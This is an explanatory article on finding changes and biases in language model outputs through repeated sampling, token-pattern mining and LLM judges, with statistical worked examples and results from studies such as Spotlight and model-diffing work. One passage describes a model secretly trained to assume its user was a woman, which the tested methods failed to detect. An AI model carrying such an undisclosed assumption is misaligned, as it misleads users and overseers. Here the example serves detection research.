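# Data mining and LLM judges as ways to explain language model behaviour and find cultural bias and task failures

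## What does a benchmark score leave out?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. People mostly describe such models by their scores on fixed tests, but they can also collect and study a large number of the texts a model writes. Two methods for this are data mining, in which a program searches the texts for patterns that nobody specified beforehand, and LLM judging, in which a researcher states a criterion and has a language model apply it to each text. Researchers combine the two to learn, for example, whether a new version of a model writes about different people than the old one did, or fails at a task the old one could do.

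### One prompt, many answers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a user's text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The system picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

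A system could always choose the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same text every time, usually bland and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw can make two answers to the same prompt differ greatly. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

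A language model can respond to the same prompt in different ways, some more probable than others. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, estimate these probabilities. They fix the prompt and the settings, run the prompt N times in fresh sessions, and group the responses that mean the same thing. If a response appears n times, its estimated probability is n/N. To compare two conditions, they add up the absolute differences in probability for each response and halve the total. The result, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no response in common. The method can miss rare responses, since one with a true probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

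Reading a single output can be very misleading. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, and most of the figures were named Elara. Someone who read only one of these biographies would have no reason to notice the name. They also interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that any single output from model A could just as well have come from model B.

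Sampling does not guarantee variety, though. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to repeat one output, and that raising the temperature does not fix this. The repetition is often an interesting fact about the model, as in the Elara example. But a hundred runs of one prompt may then reveal little more than five would, so it helps to vary the prompts as well.

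### Two models with the same score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a collection of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is how well the score supports claims about the phenomenon.

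In an invented example, two models take a benchmark of 100 reading questions, 80 set in the United States and 20 in Kenya. Separately, someone asks each model for 100 short stories about a doctor.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, US questions (of 80) | 64 | 78 |
| Correct, Kenyan questions (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Accuracy on the benchmark | 80% | 80% |
| Stories with a woman as the doctor (of 100) | 50 | 5 |

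The two models have equal scores, yet a Kenyan user would find model B close to useless. Splitting the benchmark results by country would reveal this, but someone would have to think of doing it. The difference between the models' stories is a worse problem. Their choices of doctor differ greatly, with a total variation distance of 0.45, and no reanalysis of the 100 questions can reveal this because the benchmark contains no stories.

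Real models differ in which questions they get right. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Any two models with more than 60% accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. Prompts and decoding were fixed, so random sampling cannot explain the disagreement. These models are now old, and such disagreement must shrink as scores rise, because two models that each get 98% right can differ on at most 4% of the questions. But a higher score still leaves out behaviour that the test does not measure. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one of Meta's older Llama models wrote stories with a female doctor 73% of the time, but with a male doctor 99% of the time when they named the doctor Smith.

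A benchmark score also leaves out where the errors fall, which matters a great deal. Yang and Wang simulated a drug trial in which an automatic reader marks side effects in 10,000 patient records. The drug's true effect on side effects, in the units of their statistical model, was 1.0. A reader that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. A reader that was 93.6% accurate, but whose misses fell mostly on patients who had taken the drug, gave 0.37, and one that was 93.8% accurate with the opposite slant gave 1.43. The least accurate reader gave the estimate closest to the true effect. Yang and Wang also had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a real literacy trial. The estimated benefit of the teaching ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 with human graders. An LLM judge is also an automatic reader, so a good average score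 doesn't show that estimates based on its labels are accurate.

Better benchmarks would catch some of these faults. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% relied on exact matching alone, which is of little use for judging a story. Some gaps are easy to overlook. For example, questions borrowed from an exam that forbids calculators will use convenient numbers, so the score will not predict how a model handles awkward ones. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing more representative questions and analysing the errors, and either step would have exposed model B's trouble with Kenya.

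But somebody has to suspect a problem before adding a question about it. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an evaluation can detect only what its designers built it to measure, so it misses surprising shifts between model versions. Repeating the test does not help, since a benchmark can give the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to represent, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Fixed tests are still useful for questions that someone already knows how to ask, because they are cheap to run and allow comparison across models and years, but they are a poor way to find out which questions to ask.

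### Searching and judging

People are rather bad at spotting differences by reading the outputs, which is the obvious alternative to relying on a benchmark score. Hedderich and colleagues showed 50 online participants two groups of ten texts, each at most 30 words long, and asked what differed. Fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors in the two groups differed in gender. In a pair of groups about farming, only 25% noticed that the crops differed, and 54% reported other differences that did not exist.

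*Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996) defined data mining as the use of algorithms to extract patterns from data. On the invented stories, a program that compares which tokens occur together might find that "he" and "him" are far more common in model B's, even though nobody told it to look at gender. Other programs compare texts by meaning. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meaning lie close together, and then look for clusters of nearby texts. If such a program clusters the questions that model B got wrong, the Kenyan ones may well form a cluster of their own. A person still has to read the questions in a cluster and work out what they have in common.

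Judging, by contrast, starts with a criterion. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes giving the judge a text and a prompt that explains the task. The prompt can simply ask whether an article supports a given sentence. The judge returns a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two texts. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses this method on sampled responses. For each behaviour of interest, a Google model wrote ten inputs likely to draw it out. The researchers sampled ten responses to each input, had a judge rule on each response separately, and reported the fraction that showed the behaviour.

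An LLM judge can apply criteria that counting words can't measure, such as whether a piece of advice is reckless, but it also makes mistakes and has biases. Like a benchmark, a judge with a fixed criterion misses whatever that criterion doesn't cover. For example, a judge that checks only for recklessness won't flag a model that describes a thousand doctors in a row as men.

### Finding a hypothesis and testing it

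Data mining can supply the criterion that an LLM judge needs, but only if researchers separate finding a hypothesis from testing it. Here, a hypothesis is a stated difference in behaviour, such as "model B writes about male doctors more often than model A". Fayyad and colleagues distinguished discovery, in which a system finds new patterns, from verification, in which it checks a user's hypothesis. They also warned that blind mining, which statisticians criticised as "data dredging", easily finds meaningless patterns.

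Suppose a researcher compares how often each of 1,000 words occurs in two batches of stories from the same model, and counts a word as different if chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. About 50 words will pass this test, all by chance. All 50 will look convincing when checked against the stories that suggested them, but only two or three will pass again on fresh stories.

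Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, argue that a hypothesis should at least be tested on different data from the data that suggested it, and that repeating an exploration with a new random seed does not count as confirmation. For language models, this means that new responses to the same prompts are a weak test, because they can show that a pattern was not a sampling fluke but not that it holds for other prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore divide their data by prompt, so that no prompt is used both to propose a hypothesis and to test it. On one part, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference between the two models that wrote them. On the held-out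 part, a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the proposed difference, without knowing which model wrote it.

Kempf and colleagues found a change in model behaviour that Google had not documented. They gave the same 1,000 prompts to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and to a preview of its successor. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, and a program clustered them. One cluster became the hypothesis that the preview uses tables to organise information. An LLM judge then tested this hypothesis on responses to 500 held-out prompts and found that it applied to 11.4% of the pairs. Tables are easier to count directly than most behaviours, and a direct count also showed an increase, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%.

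### Precision, recall and F1

We can measure how well a judge or a mining program works by counting its errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are in the wrong language, and a judge flags 60 outputs, 40 of them correctly. It has then missed 10 wrong-language outputs and flagged 20 others by mistake.

- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that deserved it: 40/60, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the judge flagged: 40/50, or 0.80.
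- F1 combines them, by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): here, 0.73.

Hockenmaier's *CS447 Natural Language Processing* defines F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either one is low. With perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, F1 is only 0.18. Accuracy alone would make the judge look better than it is. The judge made 30 mistakes in 1,000, so its accuracy is 97%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 95% and find no failures.

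An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error occurred, and this can matter more than the total. Bean and colleagues used a language model to screen articles for their review, with an F1 of 0.84 on a sample of 50 that people had labelled. Human reviewers then checked every article the model had accepted, so they could remove those it had wrongly included but not recover those it had wrongly rejected.

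For a mining program, precision is the share of reported patterns that reflect a real difference, and recall is the share of real differences that the program reports. Precision is easier to check, because researchers can test each reported pattern on held-out data. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real differences, which nobody has for two commercial models. Researchers get around this by planting a difference and checking whether the program finds it. Kempf and colleagues tried this with a model given extra training to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods they compared found the assumption, because it almost never showed up in the model's answers to their prompts.

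## How does pattern mining find systematic differences between texts?

Pattern mining compares two groups of texts, such as stories from two models or answers to two versions of a prompt, and searches for sets of tokens that occur more often in one group than in the other. A set of tokens, such as {he, him}, is called a token pattern. It occurs in a text if the text contains all of its tokens, in any order and any distance apart.

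Hedderich and colleagues define the task as finding the patterns whose number of occurrences differs systematically between two groups of texts, G1 and G2, meaning that the difference persists across many samples and does not come from random sampling. A pattern p occurs in a text g if p ⊆ set(g), where set(g) is the set of distinct tokens in g. A story that uses "he" forty times therefore counts the same as one that uses it once, so a mining program only needs to count the texts in each group that contain a pattern.

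### When is a difference more than chance?

The two-proportion test, a standard tool in statistics, shows how much evidence such counts provide. Suppose that "he" occurs in a share p1 of the n1 texts in G1 and a share p2 of the n2 texts in G2, and let p be its share in both groups together. Then

z = (p1 − p2) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

The z-score is the gap between the two shares, divided by the size of gap that random sampling typically produces. If the groups do not really differ, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

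| "He" in G1 | "He" in G2 | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 4.4 | about 1 in 115,000 |
| 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.4 | about 16% |
| 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.4 | about 16% |

Eight stories out of ten is the same share as 80 out of 100, but with so few stories the gap could easily be due to chance. The formula is only a rough approximation for samples this small, and an exact test gives the probability as 35%.

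These numbers only illustrate how the size of the gap and the number of texts work together. Mining programs use other criteria, and the program Premise, described below, relies mainly on data compression.

### Too many candidates

A 5% test produces about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 tokens that do not really differ, so 5,000 such tokens would produce about 250. Testing combinations of tokens adds many more. The 499,500 pairs that 1,000 tokens form could alone produce about 25,000 false alarms, and the same tokens also form 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. Each extra token doubles the number of possible sets, so 1,000 tokens form 2^1000 − 1 sets of all sizes, a number with 302 digits.

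Checking all these sets is impossible, but a program can rule out many of them without checking each one. *Rigorous and Efficient Algorithms for Significant and Approximate Pattern Mining* (Pellegrina, 2021) describes the principle that the Apriori search algorithm uses to do this. Adding a token to a pattern can never make the pattern more common. If "stethoscope" occurs in only 3 of 200 stories, then every set that includes it, such as {stethoscope, he}, occurs in at most 3. A program that ignores patterns found in fewer than ten stories can therefore discard all the sets that include "stethoscope", which are half of all possible sets. Each additional rare token lets the program discard half of the remaining sets.

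This shortcut works for finding common patterns, but not for finding patterns whose frequency differs between the groups. "She" and "nurse" might each be equally common in G1 and G2 while {she, nurse} occurs almost only in G1. A program that searches for differences therefore needs another way to rule out candidates, or has to consider only short patterns.

### Counting words

The simplest method only considers single tokens. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, introduced class-based tf-idf to describe the topics of groups of documents. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", an older formula for how important a word is to one document. The class-based version joins all the texts in a group into one long document and gives each token t in each group c a weight:

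W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times the token occurs in the group, tf(t) is the number of times it occurs across all groups, and A is the average number of words per group. The first factor gives more weight to tokens that are common in the group, and the logarithm reduces the weight of tokens that are common across all groups.

The weighting may not lower the scores of common words enough. Suppose groups G1 and G2 each contain 20,000 words, "he" occurs 600 times in G1 and 350 times in G2, and "the" occurs 1,000 times in each. With natural logarithms, "he" gets a weight of about 1,860 in G1 and 1,080 in G2, while "the" gets about 2,400 in both. So "the" ranks above "he" in G1, although it doesn't distinguish the groups. Hedderich and colleagues used a variant that dampens large counts, but the four highest-ranked tokens on a set of emails were still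 "to", "you", "and" and "your".

Class-based tf-idf is fast and can work with very few texts. But it doesn't test whether differences are due to chance, so it produces a ranked list even for two batches of stories from the same model, and the user has to decide where to cut the list off. It also can't find a difference that exists only in a combination of tokens.

### Subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery can find combinations of tokens. Researchers developed it for tables of data, where it might show that large houses near the coast have unusual prices. To apply it to texts, researchers make a table with a row for each text and a column for each token, recording whether the text contains the token. The program then searches for combinations of tokens where an unusually high share of the texts containing them come from G1.

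It ranks the combinations by a quality measure. The standard one in the program PySubgroup, according to PySubgroup's *Targets and Quality Functions*, is

quality = (N_SG / N)^α × (p_SG / N_SG − p / N)

N is the number of texts, and p is the number that belong to G1. N_SG is the number of texts that contain the pattern, and p_SG is the number of those that belong to G1. The first factor is the pattern's coverage, and the second is how much the share of G1 texts among those containing the pattern exceeds the share among all texts. The user chooses α, which sets how much weight coverage gets.

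This choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose "he" occurs in 80 of 100 stories in G1 and 50 of 100 in G2, while "golf" occurs in 10 in G1 and none in G2.

| Pattern | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {he} | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.075 |
| {golf} | 0.500 | 0.112 | 0.025 |

At α = 0, coverage doesn't affect the score, so a word that appears in a single G1 story would also score 0.5. At α = 1, the formula becomes weighted relative accuracy, which was the most widely adopted measure according to *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020).

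PySubgroup can also use the quality measure to prune the search. For each pattern, it can calculate an optimistic estimate, the highest score that any longer version of the pattern could reach. In the best case, adding tokens would exclude every G2 text and keep every G1 text. For {golf} at α = 1, this gives 10/200 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025. Since {he} already scores 0.075, a search for the single best pattern can skip every pattern that contains "golf". A word found in all 200 stories has a quality of 0 but an optimistic estimate of 0.25, so the program still has to examine its combinations.

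Pruning helps only to a limited extent. Hedderich and colleagues tried PySubgroup and a similar program, Cortana, both of which require the user to set a maximum pattern length. On emails, PySubgroup would have taken more than ten hours per prompt to search for patterns of five tokens, so they set the maximum to four.

A more basic objection to a combined score is that it hides a choice between common and striking patterns, and does not make small samples reliable. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated one subgroup that covered 8% of the data and really differed from the rest, and another that covered 15% and differed only by chance. They scored each by multiplying its coverage by a measure of how much its distribution differed from the overall one. With 30 samples from the real subgroup, the spurious one still ranked higher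 more than 20% of the time. Multiplying a noisy estimate by coverage rescales the noise and favours large subgroups that happen to look different.

They suggest instead that the user set a minimum size and ask for the most unusual subgroup at or above it. Their method first divides the data into regions where the outcome has the same distribution throughout, then combines regions until the subgroup is large enough. They proved that, if the data has this structure, the best subgroup never needs more than one incomplete region. Their experiments used tables with numerical outcomes, so we don't yet know how well the method would work on thousands of tokens. But choosing a minimum size explicitly seems sensible for texts too, because someone studying a rare failure needs a different minimum from someone studying a model's usual style.

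### Significant pattern mining

A high quality score does not guarantee that a pattern is real. *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) defines false discoveries as patterns that appear in the sample but not in the population it came from. For language models, the population is everything the models would write under the same conditions. Significant pattern mining controls the risk of false discoveries.

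A pattern mining program usually starts with a p-value for each pattern, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the pattern is equally likely in both groups. It must then correct for the number of patterns it tests, which can run to billions, as *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) notes. Pellegrina and Vandin describe several corrections in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024). The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the program reports only patterns whose corrected p-value is below 5%, the probability of any false discovery is at most 5%.

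This protection makes each difference harder to confirm as the program searches for more kinds of difference. For example, finding "he" in 80 stories against 50 has a p-value of about 0.000009. After correction for 1,000 tokens, the value is still below 1%, so "he" passes. If the program also tests every pair of those tokens, the corrected value exceeds 1 and "he" fails, even though the stories are the same.

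LAMP makes the correction for multiple testing less strict by excluding patterns that could never pass the test. For example, if a word occurs in only five of 200 stories, an exact test would give a p-value of 6% even if all five belonged to the same group, so the word doesn't have to count towards the correction. Another approach is to shuffle the group labels among the texts, run the search again, and record the strongest pattern that chance produces. Repeating this many times gives a more sensitive threshold because it accounts for the overlap between patterns, but each repetition requires another search.

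Pellegrina, Riondato and Vandin introduced a further method in *SPuManTE* (2019). It limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of reporting one or more false discoveries. Pellegrina describes how it works:

1. For every pattern, the program calculates a range of plausible values for the pattern's true probability in each group. With high probability, these ranges are correct for all patterns simultaneously.
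2. If a pattern's two ranges do not overlap, the program reports the pattern as significant.
3. If they do overlap, both groups might share some probability π. For any given π, the probability that the pattern occurs in x texts in total, a of them in G1, is C(n1, a) × C(n2, x − a) × π^x × (1 − π)^(n1 + n2 − x), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The program adds this up over all outcomes at least as unlikely as the observed one. The largest total for any π in the overlap is the p-value, though in practice the program calculates a quick upper bound.
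4. It compares the result with a corrected threshold, using a strategy similar to LAMP's to leave out hopeless patterns.

The more common Fisher's exact test avoids the unknown π by treating the total number of texts with the pattern as fixed. In the example, anyone who repeated the experiment would again get exactly 130 stories with "he". That's an odd assumption for language models, since a researcher decides how many stories to collect but not how many will contain a given word. SPuManTE fixes only the group sizes. Pellegrina found that this choice usually matters little when testing one pattern, but matters a lot at the tiny p-values that multiple testing requires.

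None of these corrections stops a program from reporting the same difference many times. If "he", "him", "his" and "himself" always occur together, and mostly in G1, they form 15 patterns that all really differ between the groups, so a program that controls false discoveries will correctly report all 15. Ten such words would form 1,023 patterns. In Pellegrina's experiments on graphs, where the patterns are pieces of a network, six of eleven datasets had more than 500,000 significant patterns.

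### Keeping only patterns that shorten the description

Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, designed Premise to return a short list without such repetition. It judges a set of patterns as a whole, using the minimum description length principle: the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Here, the model M is a set of patterns, and Premise tries to minimise

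L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the patterns and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to write down the data with their help.

For example, suppose you want to tell a colleague which stories contain "he", and the colleague already knows which group each story belongs to. You could number every possible set of 130 stories from the 200 and send the number of the right set, which takes log₂ C(200, 130), or about 183 bits. Or you could do the same for each group separately, which takes log₂ C(100, 80) + log₂ C(100, 50), or about 165 bits. The separate description is 18 bits shorter because "he" is much more common in G1. For a word that occurs in 50 stories in each group, it would be only 3 bits shorter.

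The pattern itself also takes space. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, naming one of them takes about 10 bits, and the other terms in the formula for L(M) bring the total to roughly 25. So {he} on its own would not be worth including, even though its z of 4.4 looked convincing. With 200 stories per group and the same shares, {he} would save 33 bits and still take about 25 bits to store, so it would be worth including.

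Combinations can save much more. If "he" and "his" always occur in the same stories, describing them separately takes about 365 bits, while using a single pattern {he, his} takes 165, plus about 40 to write down the pattern. But combining "New" and "York" would also save bits even if they were equally common in both groups, so compression alone would also favour word pairs that don't distinguish the groups. Premise therefore also applies Fisher's exact test and only considers patterns with a p-value below 0.01. It does not correct this threshold for the number of tests, since a pattern that passes by luck must still shorten the description to be included.

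This is also how Premise avoids redundant patterns. Once {he, his} has accounted for where both words occur, the record only needs to list any occurrences that remain. Adding {he} as a second pattern would then save almost no space in the record and would take up space itself, so Premise leaves it out.

Finding the best set of patterns is even harder than finding the best pattern. If there are K possible patterns, there are 2^K possible sets of them, and K already grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Premise uses a greedy search instead:

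1. It starts with a description that treats every token separately and ignores the groups.
2. It lists possible additions: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and combinations of existing patterns with tokens or with each other. It skips those whose parts rarely occur together.
3. Among the candidates that pass Fisher's test, it adds the one that shortens the total description most. If this merges two existing patterns, it removes the originals.
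4. It repeats this until no candidate makes the description shorter.

The search is fast, but may miss the best set, because it never considers a step that makes the description temporarily longer.

Premise can also treat related words as alternatives. For instance, it can find one pattern that combines "what" with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour", instead of three rarer patterns. It looks for alternatives among each word's five nearest neighbours in word embeddings. When Hedderich and colleagues later applied Premise to generated text, they left this feature out to make the comparison with other methods fairer.

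### Describing the errors of text classifiers

Hedderich and colleagues originally built Premise to explain the mistakes of text classifiers, which are programs that assign a label or choose an answer. Premise compared the inputs that a classifier got right with those it got wrong. If {how, many} occurs mostly in questions with wrong answers, the classifier probably has trouble counting. A word like "ducks" that is common in both groups doesn't help explain the mistakes.

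Premise found 55 patterns in about 28,000 questions put to Visual7W, a 2016 system that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures and got 54% right. SPuManTE found 575 patterns and a decision tree found 4,309. Premise's patterns indicated that the system had trouble with counting, colours, positions and reading signs. Some patterns were associated with correct answers, and these could be just as informative. For example, the system could correctly answer seemingly difficult questions about who took the photo without understanding the picture, because the answer in the dataset was nearly always "photographer".

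A second experiment tested whether the patterns could help fix errors. A program that finds names in text had an F1 score of 0.93 on its original dataset but only 0.61 on a broader one. Some of the patterns, with words such as "God" and "Jesus", led to Bible passages in the new dataset that nobody had labelled, so part of the problem lay in the test data. Extra training on five sentences for each of the 50 strongest patterns raised the program's F1 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences. The improvement is modest, but it is better evidence than a list of plausible patterns because it shows that the patterns pointed to problems that training could fix.

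The evidence that Premise finds the right patterns comes mostly from artificial data. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) compares it with more than ten other methods on data with planted patterns. Some of the other methods did not finish within 12 hours, and the rest did poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when only a few existed. Premise recovered almost all of the planted patterns. However, its developers planted the kind of pattern that it is designed to find.

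Applying Premise to language models only requires replacing the right and wrong inputs with texts from G1 and G2. The method did much worse on generated text than on the artificial data, with an exact F1 of only 0.37 on emails that contained longer planted phrases.

### What a set of tokens cannot express

All four methods reduce a text to the tokens it contains, which discards their order. "The doctor thanked the nurse" and "the nurse thanked the doctor" contain the same tokens, so no token pattern can distinguish them. If one model always has the nurse thank the doctor and another does the reverse, pattern mining will not detect the difference. Similarly, the pattern {not, good} occurs both in "the food was not good" and in "the food was good, but not cheap".

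Another problem is that paraphrase splits one large difference into many small ones. Suppose the doctor resigns in 30 of 100 stories in G1 and in none in G2. If the stories express this in ten different ways, such as "she quit", "he handed in his notice" and "it was her last day", each wording might occur in only three stories. A difference of three to none has a p-value of 25%, so none of the ten would be statistically significant. Premise's alternatives help with single words like "quit" and "resign", but not with whole phrases.

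Themes and tone are often even harder to find with pattern mining. A story can be about loneliness without using the word, and a sarcastic compliment may use the same words as a sincere one. Mining can sometimes find signs of them, such as frequent exclamation marks in informal writing, but a person then has to read the texts and work out what the tokens have in common. Hedderich and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover broad topics, the order of a text or its information density, and that mining methods might struggle with such differences.

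Differences in length can also produce misleading patterns. If one model writes stories twice as long as another's, many ordinary words will occur in more of its stories because there is more room for them. These differences are systematic and can pass significance tests, but they all reflect the difference in length, which a word count would show directly. It helps to compare the lengths of the texts before interpreting a long list of patterns.

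## What did pattern mining find when prompts and models were changed?

In July 2025 Hedderich and colleagues presented Spotlight, a method that applies programs such as Premise to the outputs of language models. It is meant for people who have changed something, such as the wording of a prompt or the version of a model, and want to know how the outputs changed. It works as follows:

1. The user samples two groups of outputs, one from before the change and one from after it.
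2. A mining program lists the token patterns whose frequency differs systematically between the groups.
3. The user reads the texts that contain each pattern and works out what the difference means.

A person has to do the last step because a pattern is only a clue. For example, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, wrote 500 stories about a Dr. Smith. The pattern {She, she} occurred in 19 of them, but only one of the 500 doctors was a woman. The other stories with the pattern presumably mention female patients or colleagues. Spotlight also counts "She" and "she" as different tokens, which explains why many of its patterns look repetitive.

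Premise took seconds, or at most minutes, to mine 500 outputs per group on a laptop. Earlier research on prompts often limited the model to one-word answers so that they were easy to count. Spotlight can compare full answers, which are what most people want from a language model.

### Three tests with planted differences

To choose a mining program, Hedderich and colleagues built three benchmarks in which they planted the differences themselves and so knew the right answers.

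The first experiment, on gender, started with 750 stories that Llama 2 wrote about a Dr. Li. It used only the 426 in which the doctor was a man, since stories about women might differ in other ways. A script then changed the pronouns in some of these stories to create two groups, one in which half of the doctors remained male and another in which between 60% and 90% did. The groups contained between 10 and 200 stories.

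The second concerns style. Llama 2 wrote 500 polite emails from a student to a professor for each of ten prompts. The researchers left half of the emails alone and made the other half less formal by replacing phrases. "Dear Professor" might become "Yo", and "I hope this email finds you well" might become "Just checking in!" Each possible replacement had a 30% chance. Pattern mining found 32 to 35 patterns per prompt, some of them ten tokens long.

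For the third, a newer Llama model wrote 10,000 positive film reviews, and the researchers replaced the positive adjectives in half of them with their opposites. The programs had to find 1,106 single words, many of them rare.

| Program | Gender, 100 stories per group | Emails, exact F1 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | Found from 70% male upwards | 0.37 | Found common words |
| Class-based tf-idf | Found at every level | 0 | Found common words |
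| PySubgroup | Found at every level | 0 | Found common and medium-frequency words |
| Cortana | Never found | 0 | Missed even common words |

SPuManTE ran out of memory.

Premise looks worse than two of its rivals on the gender benchmark because it missed the gap between 50% and 60%, but it should not report such a gap with so few stories. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 20% that chance alone would produce such a gap between two groups of 100, and Premise ignores any pattern for which this probability is 1% or more. Class-based tf-idf and PySubgroup rank patterns without such a test. The benchmark counted it as a success if they listed at least one pronoun, which they could just as easily have done if the gap had been due to chance.

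On the emails, every program except Premise had an F1 score of 0. Class-based tf-idf only considers single tokens, and PySubgroup was too slow to search for the longer phrases. Premise scored only 0.37, mainly because its patterns were often incomplete. For instance, it found {hope, email, finds, well} but missed "I" and "you", so the pattern counted as wrong, although someone reading the emails would still have recognised the phrase.

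Hedderich and colleagues therefore also calculated a softer score, which counts a pattern as correct if it shares any word with a planted one. By this standard, Premise had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7, and the other programs still did badly. The soft score is very loose, since {Dear} alone counts as finding {Dear, Professor}. Premise's usefulness to a reader is probably somewhere between what the two scores suggest.

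On the film reviews, all the programs got worse as the words got rarer, and only PySubgroup could reliably find words of medium frequency. It also took about 8 minutes, compared with 21 for Premise. But the researchers had told PySubgroup that every pattern was one token long, which a real user wouldn't know. They chose Premise for the rest of the study because it could find longer patterns and reported few false ones. That seems sensible when a person has to follow up each pattern by reading, though someone who only cares about single words might prefer PySubgroup.

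In all three benchmarks, the researchers planted the differences by replacing some tokens with others. A new model might instead tell its stories in a different order or give away the ending too early, and the benchmarks can't show how often real changes are like this.

### Could a language model do the mining?

Another way to compare the two groups of texts is to ask a language model how they differ. Hedderich and colleagues tried this on the gender benchmark with three models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, but none could process the full stories. The smaller Llama reached its maximum input length, and the larger one ran out of memory on the researchers' hardware. With GPT-4o, 50 stories per group exceeded the researchers' limit on tokens per minute.

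They then cut each story to its first two sentences. GPT-4o and the larger Llama now found a changed pronoun at every level of bias, while the smaller Llama never did.

This is weak evidence against using language models for the task, because the experiment mostly shows practical inconveniences of 2024. A hundred stories of average length come to only about 44,000 tokens, and a limit on tokens per minute restricts a customer's usage, not how much the model can read at once. The two larger models also did well on the texts they could process.

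Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark with newer models and longer inputs, but research on similar tasks suggests that long inputs would still be difficult. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could classify many pieces of text within one long input and then answer questions about the whole collection, for example by counting. The best models of the time struggled even at moderate lengths.

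Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, looked at why some of these tasks are harder than others. A model can find one fact in a collection by checking each document once, but to find all the contradictions, it may have to compare every pair of documents, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 documents. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 22 tasks with inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, its average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks where the work grows in proportion to the number of documents, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks where the work grows faster than that.

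Counting the stories that contain "he" is the easier kind of task. Looking for an unspecified difference may be closer to the harder kind, since the model has to identify which of many features vary between the groups. But this is a guess, and results for such a small model are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

Newer methods, such as those of Pope and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues, avoid the problem by showing the language model only a few texts at a time. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar procedure that can summarise the resulting differences in batches, because even their list can be too long for the model to read. A mining program needs neither step because it only has to count tokens.

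### A double bar and an agreeable persona

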